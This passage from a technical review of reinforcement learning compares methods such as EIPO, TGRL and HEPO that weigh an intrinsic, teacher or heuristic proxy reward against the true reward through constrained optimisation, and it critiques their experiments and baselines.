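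The comparison supports the constraint on average, but not in every game. On *Star Gunner*, Decoupled-RND reached 42,300, so a second policy without any constraint can account for much of EIPO's gain there. On *Phoenix*, Decoupled-RND outscored EIPO, 17,961 to 16,344. The researchers also fixed the coefficient of the divergence penalty at 1, and a different value might have changed the result.

### The result depends on the bonus

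Chen and colleagues also tried EIPO with an older bonus, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). It trains a network to predict the features of the next observation from the current one and the action, and rewards the agent for prediction errors. With the same starting α and step size as before, the gains on six Atari games were less consistent.

In *Kaboom!*, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, which produces large prediction errors, so ICM rewards the agent for dying. EIPO narrowed the gap to task-only PPO but didn't close it. In *Enduro*, a driving game, EIPO could not eliminate the effect of the ICM bonus and performed poorly. With RND instead of ICM, EIPO had scored 1,093 in *Enduro*, slightly above task-only PPO's 1,025.

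The settings for α may explain part of this. The paper limits the derivative of α to between −0.05 and 0.05. If that limit applies before multiplication by the step size, as the wording suggests, no update can change α by more than 0.00025. A run of 3,000 iterations allows at most 1,500 updates, because each cycle needs at least one min-stage and one max-stage iteration. Starting from 0.5, α could then never rise above 0.875, and the relative weight on the bonus, 1/(1 + α), could never fall below 0.53. A multiplier that changes this slowly avoids large swings, but it can't correct a badly misleading bonus within one run. Chen and colleagues say that the best starting value and step size may depend on the bonus, and they leave the question open.

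No setting of α can make an uninformative bonus useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent facing an alarm whose display can show 0, 1, 2 or 3, with a count-based bonus that is larger for labels the agent has seen less often. Inspecting the alarm produces at most two nonzero readings in the whole history. Keeping the display active produces more of the labels and, over a long enough period, earns a larger bonus. The bonus therefore rewards variety in what the agent sees, even when that variety teaches it nothing about the world. Under EIPO, such an agent would satisfy the constraint as long as the task-only policy had also failed to find any true reward.

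One response is to design a bonus that disappears once it is no longer needed. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the usual weighted sum as a regularised version of a constrained problem, and warns that a persistent bonus may bias the final policy. It recommends bonuses that measure what the agent has yet to learn about the environment and exclude randomness, so that they fade to zero on their own. In Chen and colleagues' corridor, such a bonus would fade once the agent had learned that the dots move at random.

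### Other routes since 2022

Later methods share EIPO's aim but mostly drop the constraint. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that EIPO needs extra networks and doesn't guarantee that the best policies for the true reward stay the best. Their method, ADOPS, the 2025 construction described earlier, uses the agent's value estimates to edit the bonus so that worse actions still look worse. Where necessary, it also raises the bonus on actions that are at least as good as average.

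They tested ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, along with earlier methods that offer a similar guarantee. One takes back the whole bonus at the end of the episode, and it never scored a point. Its final penalty has to offset all the discounting since the bonus was given, so with γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus from the first step takes a penalty about 23,000 times as large. A second method reduces the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. It did well early on, but its score fell sharply as the bonus ran out and never recovered. This supports Chen and colleagues' doubts about fixed schedules, because the agent evidently still needed the bonus when the schedule removed it.

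The best version of ADOPS introduces its corrections gradually because the value estimates are unreliable at first. Over 20 runs, it beat plain RND by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.038). Forbes and colleagues didn't run EIPO. Lee and colleagues did, and their method, HEPO, outperformed EIPO on this game. HEPO uses a different reference policy and collects data with both policies in every iteration.

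EIPO uses one multiplier for the whole environment, although an agent may know one region thoroughly and another hardly at all. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a separate weight on the bonus for each state. The network learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the true return that follows. On four of five small grid-world tasks, such as finding a key to unlock a door, the method learned faster and more steadily than PPO with an ICM bonus at a fixed weight. The exception was a large empty room, where most runs earn nothing. Without variation in the true return, the network had no correlation to learn from, and the weights stayed near their starting value. In the door tasks, once the true return varied, the weights fell as training progressed, much as the relative weight on the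 bonus falls when α rises in EIPO. But a correlation can't show that the bonus caused the later reward, and the method doesn't require the true return to reach any particular level.

Cho and Tran (2026) avoid summing the two rewards in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*. Their algorithm, IRPO, copies a base policy several times and gives each copy a different proxy reward, designed to send it to distant parts of the environment. Each copy takes five policy-gradient steps on its own proxy. IRPO then computes the gradient of the true return for each final copy and uses the chain rule to pass it back through the five steps to the base policy. Copies with higher true returns get more weight in this update. The base policy moves toward one that a few steps on a proxy reward can turn into a policy with a high true return.

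The proxy determines where the copies explore, but the base policy is never rewarded for proxy return, so there is no weight or multiplier to set. IRPO does have other settings, such as the number of exploratory steps. With two steps, final performance was poor, and with ten, the algorithm needed more data without performing better. The gradient is also biased, and IRPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if some copy can reach it in the allotted number of steps.

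In nine sparse-reward environments, with ten seeds each, IRPO reached the highest final performance in seven and matched one or two baselines in the other two. One baseline, a newer variant of RND that adds its bonus to the true reward, failed completely on a task where a robot arm must reach a target. Cho and Tran attribute this failure to the difficulty of learning from the sum of the two rewards, but they didn't test EIPO, which was designed to solve that problem. All nine environments involve moving to a goal, so it isn't known how IRPO would do on games like those in Chen and colleagues' study.

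## Does the same constraint work when the proxy is agreement with a teacher?

A teacher can show an agent what to do long before the agent finds any reward by itself. But the teacher may be mediocre, or it may act on information that the agent won't have. Shenfeld and colleagues designed TGRL (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning) for both cases. Like EIPO, it trains a task-only policy alongside the main one and requires the main policy to earn at least as much true return as the task-only one. TGRL did well in their tests, but its task-only policy benefits from the teacher more than you would expect from the constraint.

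### Why a perfect imitator fails

In the Tiger Door maze, a corridor leads to a fork. One branch ends at a goal and the other at a trap, and the two swap places at random between episodes. The teacher sees the goal and takes the shortest path to it. The agent, called the student, can't see the goal until it touches a button elsewhere in the maze. A student that copies the teacher walks straight to the fork, where the teacher goes left in some episodes and right in others. The student can't tell these episodes apart, so it guesses and reaches the goal half the time. More demonstrations don't help, because the teacher never touches the button.

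*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two doors. The correct door gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives 0. Listening reveals the correct door but subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Guessing yields 0.5 on average, while listening first yields 0.9. Imitation can fail even in a variant without listening, where the correct door gives 2 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. Always choosing left yields 1 on average, but a student that copies the teacher's even split between the doors averages 0.75.

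In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in models that answer questions about images. The teacher sees an enlarged crop of the relevant detail, while the student sees the whole image and can call a zoom tool. The original model used the tool for every question. Four published students trained to match such a teacher used it for only 7.1 to 58.7 per cent of questions, and they said yes to false claims 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original model. To remedy this, Dai and colleagues reward the student separately for zooming in on the right region.

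### The constraint and the imitation weight

TGRL's proxy reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have taken it. This is 0 if the teacher was certain to take the action and about −4.6 if the teacher gave it a probability of 1 per cent. With w as the fixed weight on the proxy return H, the problem is

maximise J(π) + wH(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_J)

where π_J is the task-only policy. Collecting the terms of the Lagrangian gives

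J(π) + wH(π) + α( J(π) − J(π_J) ) = (1 + α) [ J(π) + (w/(1 + α)) H(π) ] − αJ(π_J)

The last term doesn't depend on π, so the main policy learns from the true reward plus imitation weighted by w/(1 + α), which can never exceed w. Shenfeld and colleagues set w to 3 and started α at 9, so the initial imitation weight is 0.3.

The multiplier follows the usual rule:

α ← α − η( J(π) − J(π_J) )

This step, Equation 7 in the paper, makes the student imitate the teacher more when the main policy is ahead and less when it is behind. Algorithm 1 has a plus sign in the same step instead, which would weaken the teacher's influence whenever the teacher was helping.

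Li and colleagues' door example shows how large α may need to be. Suppose the proxy reward is 0 for the teacher's action and −4 for any other, with no discounting. A student that guesses has J = 0.5 and H = −2, because it disagrees with the teacher half the time. A student that listens first has J = 0.9 and H = −4, because the teacher never listens. At the initial weight of 0.3, guessing scores −0.1 and listening scores −0.3, so the student learns to guess. Listening scores higher only when the weight is below 0.2, which requires α above 14.

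Whether α rises that far depends on the task-only policy. If that policy has learned to listen, the guessing student earns 0.4 less than it does, and α rises. If the policy is untrained and picks among the three actions at random, it earns 0.45, which is less than the guessing student earns, so α falls and the student imitates the teacher even more.

### What the no-gap proposition covers

The task-only policy improves during training, so TGRL works on a sequence of problems with reference levels b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Shenfeld and colleagues state in a proposition that none of these problems has a duality gap if the true and proxy rewards are bounded. If the levels converge, the problem at the limiting level has no gap either. The logarithm in the proxy reward is minus infinity when the teacher gives an action zero probability, so TGRL clips the proxy reward to keep it bounded.

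The proof relies on Paternain and colleagues' theorem, so it also needs strict feasibility. The proposition as stated covers every real reference level, including levels no policy can reach. The appendix corrects this by assuming each level is at least a small ε below the best attainable return. If the task-only policy becomes optimal, the designer can set the level to its return minus ε. The appendix also assumes the levels never decrease.

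These assumptions leave much unproved about the networks that TGRL trains. Paternain and colleagues showed that a small gap can remain with networks. A network's return often drops during training, so the levels may well decrease. TGRL also adjusts α after a limited number of policy updates, without first finding the best policy for the current α, and the proposition doesn't show that this procedure converges. The proposition also doesn't rule out the uselessly low level that results when the task-only policy never receives any reward.

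### A shared memory for both policies

Unlike EIPO, TGRL uses off-policy algorithms, which can learn from another policy's experience. Each policy collects half of the new runs, which go into a replay buffer that both policies learn from. The task-only policy can therefore learn from successes that the teacher helped the main policy find.

Shenfeld and colleagues found this sharing necessary for good performance. They compared shared and separate buffers on a task called Light-Dark Ant, in which a four-legged robot must detour through a lit area to find out where it is. They explain that a task-only policy trained only on its own data may stay weak, which makes the constraint too easy to satisfy.

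The buffer also supplies the estimate of J(π) − J(π_J). The performance-difference lemma gives the gap between the return of the stored runs and the return of either policy. Subtracting one gap from the other leaves

J(π) − J(π_J) = E_B[ Σ γᵗ ( A_J(sₜ, aₜ) − A_π(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where E_B is the average over stored runs, and A_J and A_π are the advantages under the task-only and main policies. Suppose that the stored runs have an average return of 6, the task-only policy 5 and the main policy 8. The stored actions then have advantages that add up to +1 under the task-only policy and −2 under the main policy, and the difference is 3, as it should be.

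This formula requires accurate advantages for both policies, but not probability ratios or clipping. According to the appendix, TGRL trains its Q-value networks only for the main policy. If both sets of advantages use these Q-values, the stored action's value cancels, leaving the Q-value of the main policy's actions minus that of the task-only policy's actions, averaged over the stored states. TGRL trains the task-only policy to choose the actions with the highest Q-values for the true reward. If that training succeeded completely, this difference could never be positive, and α could only rise.

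In practice training is never complete, and Shenfeld and colleagues normalise the estimate before using it, so α may still fall. But they describe the comparison as one with an agent that learns without a teacher, and TGRL's task-only policy doesn't quite fit that description because it learns from the main policy's data and Q-values.

### Results in mazes and with a robot hand

Shenfeld and colleagues tested TGRL on Tiger Door, Light-Dark Ant and two other tasks in which the teacher knows more than the student. In Lava Crossing, the student must cross a maze of lava but sees only the 5 × 5 patch in front of it. In Memory, it must visit a room to learn which of two objects to touch. TGRL solved all four tasks with the same values of w, η and the initial α. COSIL, a method that keeps the student at a set distance from the teacher, did about as well on three of them, but only after a search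 over eight distances for each task.

ADVISOR, another earlier method, reduces imitation in states where the student lacks the information to copy the teacher. It did no better than pure imitation on Tiger Door. The student can copy the teacher until it reaches the fork, but by then it has already missed the button.

The hardest test used a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with human-like fingers, which had to turn a pen to a target orientation. The teacher knew the pen's position and velocity, while the student had to work them out by touch alone. A trial succeeded if the pen came within 0.1 radians of the target. The teacher succeeded in 78 per cent of trials, TGRL in 73 per cent, a student trained purely to imitate the teacher in 54 per cent, and reinforcement learning without a teacher in 47 per cent. TGRL also did better than every fixed imitation weight the researchers tried on this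 task. Its own imitation weight started high and fell as the student improved.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested suboptimal teachers by building some that succeeded less often. The table gives the student's final success rate, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Teacher's success rate | Student on Tiger Door | Student on Lava Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 97% |
| 40% | 100% | 65% |

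The student outperformed every imperfect teacher, but on Lava Crossing a poor teacher still limited its performance. Reinforcement learning alone never solved that maze, so a task-only policy trained on its own data would not have set a useful level for the student to match. On a version of the pen task in which the student could see everything, TGRL soon matched a suboptimal teacher and then outperformed it. It ended at about the level of reinforcement learning alone, so the teacher sped up learning but didn't improve the final result.

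Li and colleagues later tested TGRL independently on another simulated four-legged robot. TGRL learned more efficiently than its base algorithm when the student had all the teacher's information, and did about as well when some of it was missing. The constraint requires no more than this, but Li and colleagues object that such methods waste an expensive teacher.

One alternative is to change the teacher. One method trains the teacher together with the student and repeatedly pulls it back towards what the student can copy. This method found the best policy in both door problems. *RAIL* (2026) lets the teacher act only on information that the student could also recover. In Tiger Door, a teacher under that restriction would have to press the button itself.

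### Later methods that compare scores

The closest recent relative of TGRL is a method for language models called GATS, which Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Guide, Then Let Go*. It adds distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, to reinforcement learning on tasks such as online shopping. The weight on distillation is

max( 1 − student's score / teacher's score, 0 )

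GATS permanently removes the teacher once the student's recent average score reaches the teacher's. It therefore compares the student with the teacher rather than with a task-only learner. This avoids training another policy, but it means that GATS increases imitation when the student scores low, whereas TGRL reduces imitation if the task-only policy is doing better. In Tiger Door, a student stuck at 50 per cent with a perfect teacher would keep a distillation weight of 0.5 indefinitely.

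GATS did well when the teacher was a smaller model that the student could outperform. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, its average success rate was 64.8 per cent, compared with 53.0 per cent for reinforcement learning alone. A fixed distillation weight gave only 39.1 per cent, slightly below the teacher's 40.9 per cent. *ATOD* (2026), which fades the teacher out on a schedule without comparing scores, reached 49.7 per cent.

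However, a good schedule can come close to GATS. In a separate comparison on three test sets, a linear fade over 20 updates averaged 68.3 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for GATS. Huang and colleagues found that schedule only by trying several lengths, and the best length varied between tasks.

*SymVD* (Choi, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar rule for robot arms, with a target of 1.05 times the teacher's average reward. The imitation weight tends to rise while the student is below the target, so SymVD has the same difficulty as GATS when the student can't match the teacher.

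### Constraints on closeness to the teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues left for future work an imitation weight that varies from state to state. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) train a network to output a separate multiplier for each state. They reverse TGRL's constraint by maximising J while keeping the robot's actions close to those of a human who sometimes takes over. The robot has more freedom in states where the human's actions vary more. On real robots, the method reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time a leading alternative took.

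Variation in a human teacher's actions is a sensible sign of uncertainty, but in Tiger Door it would mislead the student. The teacher there always moves the same way before the fork, so the constraint would be tightest where the student needs to leave the teacher's path and head for the button.

Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation*, also limit the distance from the teacher. They thought training a Lagrange multiplier with large teacher models would take too much computation, so they heavily penalize a response once its total divergence exceeds the limit. Neither method guarantees any particular level of true return.

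### Judging each piece of advice

A teacher can be better than the student overall and still give it bad advice, for instance by starting a proof that the student can't finish. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, prove that adding the true reward doesn't remove this problem. For any fixed imitation weight, they construct a two-step task in which a small update on reward plus imitation makes the student worse, even though the teacher outperforms it. TGRL adjusts its weight, but only in response to a difference in overall return, so it can't separate good advice from bad within a run.

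To test how often a teacher model's token choices help a student model, Sabbaghi and colleagues took 512 of the student's answers to mathematics problems. In each answer, they found the point where the two models disagreed most, replaced the student's token with the one the teacher preferred, and had the student generate the rest. This corrected 9.6 per cent of the answers and made 9.8 per cent wrong that had been right.

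Their method, AOPD, therefore weights each of the teacher's actions by its advantage for the current student, which it estimates from the student's own runs. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) has a similar aim but takes a trial step towards the teacher, measures the effect on reward and then adjusts the weight of each token. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 35.0 per cent with AOPD, 32.6 per cent with the better form of plain distillation and 25.0 per cent with a method that adds reward to distillation. But on a biology test with only 50 questions, AOPD lowered one model's score from 36 to 32 per cent, while plain distillation raised it to 44.

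## How does HEPO use the proxy-only policy as the level to beat?

EIPO and TGRL take their required level from a task-only policy, which is of little use when the true reward is too sparse for that policy to learn from. HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization) takes it from a policy trained on the proxy alone. Lee and colleagues presented the method at NeurIPS in 2024 and revised the paper in July 2025. With π_H for the proxy-only policy, the problem is

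maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

### Improvement instead of invariance

Lee and colleagues object that potential-based shaping guarantees policy invariance only with unlimited training data. An engineer who stops after 1,500 iterations may still get a worse policy than training on the raw heuristic reward would have produced.

HEPO aims for policy improvement rather than optimality, meaning that the new policy should do at least as well as the one the engineer would otherwise have used. In robotics that is usually the proxy-only policy, because the standard benchmarks come with elaborate hand-written rewards. An engineer can check for improvement at any time by measuring the true returns of both policies, but can't tell whether a half-trained policy is on its way to the optimum.

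### Two policies, one batch of data

HEPO starts with α = 0 and trains both policies from scratch. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Collect half of the runs with the main policy π and half with π_H.
2. Update π with PPO on all the runs, using the advantage (1 + α)A_r + A_h, where A_r is for the true reward and A_h for the proxy.
3. Update π_H on the same runs, using A_h alone.
4. Estimate J(π) − J(π_H) and adjust α.

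The total number of runs is the same as for ordinary PPO, so the second policy requires more memory and computation but no extra simulation. HEPO also avoids EIPO's rule for deciding which policy acts.

Each policy learns partly from actions that the other one chose, so PPO's probability ratio divides the learning policy's probability of an action by that of the policy that took it. Suppose π_H takes an action with probability 0.5, π would take it with probability 0.1, and the action has a positive advantage. The ratio is then 0.2. With clipping at 1.2, making the action more likely improves the objective until π takes it with probability 0.6. If the advantage is negative, the ratio is already below the lower limit of 0.8, so the step has no effect on π. π can therefore learn from π_H's good actions without copying its bad ones. Lee and colleagues note that the clipping also penalises π for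 behaving differently from π_H.

π has to reach the current return of this companion, which has learned from shared data. A proxy-only policy trained on the whole data budget might earn a higher return, so satisfying the constraint doesn't guarantee that HEPO will beat ordinary training on the proxy. Only experiments can show whether it does.

### Measuring the difference from both sides

By the performance-difference lemma, J(π) − J(π_H) is the sum of the advantages under π_H, averaged over runs of π. Swapping the two policies gives the same number with the opposite sign. HEPO has fresh runs from both policies, so it uses both versions:

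α ← α − (η/2) ( E_π[A_{π_H}] − E_{π_H}[A_π] )

where A_{π_H} and A_π are advantages for the true reward under the two policies. In the example of the door with two locks, let π always turn the key and let π_H turn it half the time at each lock. The advantages under π_H add up to 0.75, as before. In the other direction, walking away from a lock has an advantage of −1 under π. The policy π_H walks away from the first lock on half of its runs and from the second on a quarter, for a total of −0.75. Both directions give a difference of 0.75. Neither needs the probability ratios and clipping that make EIPO's estimate pessimistic.

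Using both sides also helps cancel errors that the two policies' value networks share, a benefit the paper doesn't mention. HEPO fits both networks to the pooled runs without correcting for which policy chose each action, so both drift towards the value of an even mixture of the two policies. A one-sided estimate would therefore compare π with that mixture rather than with π_H. If both sides use the same value function V, however inaccurate, the one-step advantages add up to J(π) − V(s₀) on one side and J(π_H) − V(s₀) on the other, and subtracting removes V. The factor of one half makes the result half the true difference, but the sign is right. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because HEPO averages over steps and uses multi-step advantage estimates.

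Lee and colleagues found that the estimate tends to explode, so they take the median of the last eight estimates. If seven of them lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the other is −50, the mean is about −6 and would push α sharply up, while the median stays between 0.1 and 0.2. They pass the median to Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Using the median adds some delay, since about half of the stored estimates have to change sign before the median does.

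### Results on 29 robot tasks

The main benchmark has nine tasks from the Isaac Gym simulator, such as running, flying and opening a cabinet, and 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as throwing and catching an object. Each method ran with five random seeds per task. For running and flying, the true reward measures progress, speed or closeness to a target. For manipulation, it is 1 when the robot has reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

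To combine results across tasks, Lee and colleagues rescaled each return so that a random policy gets 0 and the average proxy-only policy gets 1. They then took the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest. The table gives their results.

| Method | Reward used in training | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | r + γh(next step) − h | 0.02 |
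| Task-only | r | 0.17 |
| EIPO | r and h, with the task-only policy as reference | 0.27 |
| Heuristic-guided RL | r plus a fading share of h | 0.70 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | r + h | 0.84 |
| Proxy-only | h | 0.98 |
| HEPO | r and h, with the proxy-only policy as reference | 1.13 |

HEPO was the only method to beat proxy-only training. A HEPO run outscored a proxy-only run on the same task with probability 0.62, compared with 0.29 for EIPO and 0.17 for training on the true reward alone. Shaping did no better than training on the true reward alone, and EIPO did only slightly better.

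A probability of 0.62 means that proxy-only training still does as well or better in about four comparisons out of ten. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended both this measure and the interquartile mean. They found that a number of published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 per cent, and HEPO's gain is in that range. Lee and colleagues call the gain statistically significant because the confidence interval lies above 0.5. Agarwal and colleagues advise against such verdicts and prefer reporting the size of the effect, which here is about 15 per cent in the interquartile mean.

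### How strong were the baselines?

The ranking depends partly on how the researchers set up the other methods. For the fixed weight, they tried several values on three tasks and then used a weight of 1 on all 29. The comparison therefore shows that HEPO beats a single weight used for every task, but not that it beats a weight tuned for each one. HEPO is supposed to replace that tedious tuning.

The shaping baseline uses the heuristic reward at each step as the potential, which is an odd choice for many of these tasks. The heuristic for a running robot mostly rewards speed. If that reward is a steady 10 per step and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 per step, so the robot gets a large reward for speeding up and almost none for running fast. Several of the heuristics also penalise large actions, but the invariance theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state.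 *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the scale and offset of a potential should suit the starting Q-values and the external reward. A score of 0.02 is therefore strong evidence against this potential but weak evidence against shaping in general.

The invariance guarantee is about the best policy, but Lee and colleagues measured policies after limited training. Their result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the guarantee rarely holds in practice. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* explains why even a perfect potential, one equal to the best attainable long-term return from each state, may not speed up learning. An agent could use it to choose well by looking one step ahead, but a standard algorithm still estimates consequences over the full horizon.

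The heuristic-guided baseline has a similar problem. That method needs an estimate of the long-term return from a state, but the comparison gives it the reward for a single step. For a robot that earns 1 at every step, the long-term return with γ = 0.99 is 100, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 100. HEPO matched but did not beat the heuristic-guided method on a sparse reaching task from that method's paper, with the paper's code and tuned settings.

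The proxies are also unusually good. For Ant, the four-legged runner, the published code defines the proxy as H = J + G, where J is the true reward and G is the sum of various bonuses and penalties. The "proxy-only" policy therefore already trains on the true reward, and the fixed-weight baseline trains on 2J + G. The humanoid and helicopter proxies also contain the true reward as a term, and two of the hand tasks pay a bonus for reaching the goal. These benchmarks test whether HEPO can improve on a reward that experts have already balanced by hand. They are a much weaker test of whether it prevents reward hacking when the proxy and the task conflict.

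### Rewards written by twelve students

A second experiment used less polished proxies. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write a reward for a robot arm that opens a cabinet drawer. The students had little time to write a reward, train a policy with it, look at videos and learning curves, and revise. To avoid favouring one algorithm, half the students tested their drafts with HEPO and the other half with PPO. The researchers then trained new policies with all twelve final rewards.

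In the scores below, 1 is what PPO achieves with the benchmark's own expert reward. The robot earns a true reward of 1 for each step on which the drawer is open, so it scores higher if it opens the drawer sooner.

| Students' rewards | PPO on the proxy alone | HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 8 and 11 | 1.49 to 1.62 | 2.09 to 2.16 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
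| 9, 10 and 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

HEPO did significantly better than the other methods on nine of the twelve rewards, meaning that its confidence interval lay wholly above theirs. One of the nine is reward 4, where it scored 0.07 against zero. Over all twelve, Lee and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 0.94 for HEPO (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.03) and 0.44 for PPO (0.37 to 0.52). These averages seem to be on a different scale from the individual scores, since the middle six of the twelve scores average about 1.5 for HEPO and 0.7 for PPO, but HEPO's average is about twice PPO's in both cases.

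HEPO's results are most impressive for rewards 5 and 6, where PPO did poorly and HEPO did about as well, or nearly as well, as it did with much better proxies. Reward 5 resembles the expert reward but gives the penalty for large actions a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that HEPO handles badly scaled terms better than PPO. However, five of the students wrote rewards that beat the expert one with plain PPO, so the collection is less uniformly bad than "non-expert" implies.

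HEPO also has more information than PPO in this comparison, because it trains on both the true reward and the proxy, while PPO trains only on the proxy. The study doesn't include the natural control, which is PPO trained on r + h. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain on reward 5 comes from the constraint and how much comes from adding a signal for when the drawer is open.

### Proxies that point the wrong way

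Rewards 9 and 12 had the wrong sign in the distance term, so they encouraged the robot to move away from the cabinet. Every method, including HEPO, scored zero on them. The constraint can't help when π_H never opens the drawer, because the required level is then zero, and a main policy that also never opens it meets that level exactly. The multiplier therefore does not rise, as in EIPO when the task-only policy finds no reward.

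A designer with several candidate proxies could instead use *ORSO* (2024), which trains a separate policy for each candidate reward, measures every policy on the true reward during training, and uses those measurements to decide which one to train next. With the twelve student rewards as candidates, such a method could stop training policies on the two with the wrong sign and train more on the better ones. However, it doesn't correct the flaws of the proxy it picks.

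Across the twelve rewards, HEPO's average score correlates at 0.9 with that of PPO trained on the proxy alone. Lee and colleagues infer that better heuristics improve HEPO's results. Much of the correlation comes from the four rewards on which PPO scored zero and HEPO scored at or near zero. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.8, and on six of those HEPO scored between 2.0 and 2.2 while PPO ranged from 0.66 to 1.62. A proxy apparently has to be good enough to produce some successes, but beyond that point its quality affects HEPO's score much less than PPO's.

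### How much does the multiplier contribute?

As shown earlier, the constraint is redundant under exact optimisation, so it can help only while training falls short of the optimum. HEPO's benefit must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from a better definition of the final policy. The obvious interpretation is that HEPO acts as an adaptive weight. The relative weight on the proxy, 1/(1 + α), starts at 1, falls while the main policy does worse than π_H, and rises again after it does better.

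Several details of the experiments suggest this is only part of the explanation. One is that α can't go below zero, so HEPO can lower the proxy's weight but never raise it above 1. Yet in the benchmark, training on the proxy alone did better than adding the true reward with equal weight, and training on the true reward alone did very badly. So when HEPO's policy falls behind the proxy-only policy, it isn't obvious that shifting weight from the proxy to the true reward would help.

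The multiplier's step size raises a similar doubt. The paper lists 0.01, but the training command in the official code, Improbable AI's *hepo*, uses 0.0001. Each Adam step is usually no larger than the step size, so the step size times the number of iterations is a rough ceiling on α.

| Task | Iterations | Highest α, step size 0.0001 | Lowest proxy weight | Highest α, step size 0.01 | Lowest proxy weight |
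|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 15 | 0.06 |
| Ant | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 30 | 0.03 |
| One-handed cube turning | 15,000 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 150 | 0.01 |

At the smaller step size, HEPO on the cabinet task is nearly the same as training with a fixed weight of 1, apart from the companion policy. Lee and colleagues ran HEPO with both step sizes on these three tasks and describe it as robust. They call this a test of α's starting value, but the plotted results are for the two step sizes. The robustness means that, on the cabinet task at least, either α stayed small in both cases or its movement made little difference.

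They also multiplied the proxy by fixed weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 5. Ordinary training on the weighted sum was sensitive to the weight on all three tasks, while HEPO did well over a wide range. The multiplier can't explain HEPO's good results at small weights, because it can only reduce the proxy's share further.

Shared data could explain them. Half of the main policy's experience comes from a companion that is trained on the proxy and often succeeds at the task. A main policy trained almost entirely on the true reward can learn from those successes. This would also account for EIPO's low score. If EIPO's companion, the task-only policy, had learned nothing, the constraint would be slack, α would fall towards zero, and EIPO would be training on roughly J + H, which scored 0.84 by itself. EIPO scored only 0.27, possibly because a companion that never succeeds supplies useless data as well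 as a low level to beat, though EIPO's other approximations may also have contributed.

The ablations don't separate the two explanations. Switching to a task-only reference made HEPO notably worse, but it changed both the required level and the source of half the data. Another ablation kept the proxy-only reference but had the two policies take turns collecting data, as in EIPO. Performance dropped in the middle of training and never caught up with the joint version. Lee and colleagues suspect that a batch from one policy is too unlike what the other would do, which makes PPO's updates less effective. This shows that the way HEPO gathers data matters, but gives no information about the multiplier's effect.

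### An experiment that would separate them

The missing experiment would vary the data and the multiplier independently while giving the main policy the same number of runs to learn from in every condition.

| Condition | Half of the data from π_H | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| HEPO | Yes | Updated from J(π) − J(π_H) |
| Shared data only | Yes | Fixed at 0 |
| Replayed multiplier | Yes | Copied from an earlier HEPO run |
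| Constraint only | No, π_H serves only as a reference | Updated from J(π) − J(π_H) |
| Plain sum | No | Fixed at 0 |

The constraint is justified only if full HEPO beats both shared data with α fixed at 0 and the replayed multiplier. If fixing α at 0 does as well as HEPO, the constraint is unnecessary on these tasks. If the replayed multiplier matches HEPO and the fixed one doesn't, changing the weight helps, but a schedule could replace the comparison of returns.

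Longer training would test the redundancy argument. As optimisation becomes closer to exact, the plain sum should catch up with the proxy-only policy, α should fall back to zero, and HEPO's lead over the plain sum should disappear. The test should include a task like the example with policies A, B and C, where the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return of 4 and the best policy has 10. HEPO should do worse on that task with more training, because a good enough optimiser will find C, which satisfies the constraint. No published HEPO results come from a task with a known conflict of this kind.

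### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Lee and colleagues state that HEPO has no theoretical guarantee of converging to the optimal policy. They hope that recent theory on how shaping affects the amount of data an agent needs might supply one. But the redundancy argument implies that any guarantee would need conditions on the proxy, because for some proxies the exact solution to HEPO's problem isn't optimal for the task.

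The other limit is that HEPO needs a second policy. This is a minor problem for robot control, where each training run fits on a single consumer graphics card. The 2025 version of the paper adds that the memory needed for two policies may hinder the use of HEPO with large language models, and proposes a single-policy version as future work. If the benefit comes mainly from the second policy's data, a single-policy version would lose it, unless stored runs from an earlier proxy-only policy could replace that data.

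## What goes wrong when the best true return is estimated during training?

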